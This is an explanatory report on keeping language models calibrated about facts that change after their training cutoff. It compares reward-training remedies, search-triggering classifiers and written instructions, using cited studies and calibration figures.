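| Stated confidence | Reward during training | Reward 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

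Training favours an answer of 0.90, but 0.43 would be the better answer by the later date. Nobody applies the reward after release, so nothing corrects the model. Labels for when to search also go out of date. If the model can give a café's hours correctly from memory during training, Tang and colleagues' method labels the question "no search" and penalises every search. The model may then still avoid searching after the hours have changed.

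PAT-Questions is a test that keeps its answers current by rerunning the database queries that produced them. A developer could update a training set the same way, so that training doesn't reward outdated answers. But this helps only until training ends, so the model would also need to learn to become less confident as time passes.

One possible remedy is to vary the date given in the prompt. The model would see the same question with several dates and earn more reward if its stated confidence fell as the date moved further from the training data. Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) report a partly similar method in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, in which Dhingra and colleagues gave a language model a timestamp so that its remembered answer depended on the year. That teaches a model which answer belongs to which year, but not how much to doubt an answer for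 a date after its training data ends. A model may also learn to repeat the date without using it. In Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to state the year in its instructions but seldom treated that year as the present.

Developers have no correct answers to train on for dates still in the future. They would have to use an estimate, such as the one from the earlier formula, and the model would also learn any errors in that estimate.

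Another remedy is to train on questions whose answers changed after the cutoff, mixed with similar ones whose answers didn't. Elbadry and colleagues used such changes to train their probe, but it only reads the model's internal signals and doesn't alter its answers. The training questions would have to be new, since recent models can already answer many questions in older sets from memory, as *LiveNewsBench* found with FreshQA. The unchanged facts are needed too. Models answered fewer than 2% of the recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) without searching, and a model trained only on questions like those would learn never to answer from memory.

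However, developers have little time to collect changes between a model's training cutoff and its release. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out less than six months after its cutoff. If a developer collected changes for four months, about 15% of two-year facts would have changed, and a model that started at 0.9 confidence would learn to state about 0.76. That is still far too high for a user who asks 18 months after the cutoff. The model would also have to learn to lower its confidence further based on the stated date, so the two remedies would probably work best together.

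A simpler option is to train on labels that don't expire. "The café closed at 18:00 in January 2026" stays true even if the café later changes its hours. A developer could reward the model for giving the right answer for a stated month, with calibrated confidence, and use software with access to today's date to adjust that confidence for the answer's age. That software would still need a good estimate of how long facts like opening hours stay the same.

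### Training compared with outside controls

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and either give it a written instruction or add a classifier that triggers a search when the answer to a question seems likely to change.

| | Training | Outside classifier | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A training run, usually repeated for each new model | Training a smaller model and running it on every question | A little extra text in every prompt |
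| Reliability | Good on familiar questions, weaker on new kinds | Good for judging volatility, mixed for judging answers | Varies by model |
| Correcting a mistake | Retrain and test again | Change the threshold or retrain the classifier | Edit the text |

Instructions are the easiest option but often have little effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, telling the model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Zhou and colleagues found that adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt made a model abstain more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't. Both results come from small models, and larger ones may follow instructions better.

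A classifier that judges whether an answer is right can work well if it is large enough. The one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had a calibration error of 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03, but it was as large as the model it checked. Ma and colleagues' much smaller classifier had an AUROC of only 0.64 on the mathematics contest, compared with 0.91 for their trained model. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a model with a classifier scored 11.4% on the easy questions, barely more than the 11.2% it would have scored by answering "No Answer" to every question.

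Judging whether a question is volatile seems to be easier, as the small EG-E5 classifier showed. Even simple rules can be enough for some uses. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,145 questions to decide when to search and whether a question concerned the present, the past or no particular time. On 770 test questions, it produced no more right answers than their hand-written rules, although it saved them from maintaining a list of questions that need no search. The study was small and used a simple program to extract answers from the documents, so a full assistant might benefit more from the trained model.

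For a direct question about opening hours, prices or stock, an outside classifier is therefore better. If it wrongly treats ropeway timetables as stable, the developer can fix that in an afternoon without affecting anything else the assistant does. The developer can also supply today's date and the training cutoff from outside.

Controls outside the model work less well when the question doesn't mention the fact that may have changed. A classifier given the request "plan three days in Normandy" can't detect that the reply will recommend a closed museum. Software could check the draft reply for such facts, but the assistant would then have to rewrite its plan around each closure. Training could teach the assistant to check places as it chooses them. The training would have to include trips on which every museum is open, and penalize unnecessary checks, or the assistant would learn to check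 everything.
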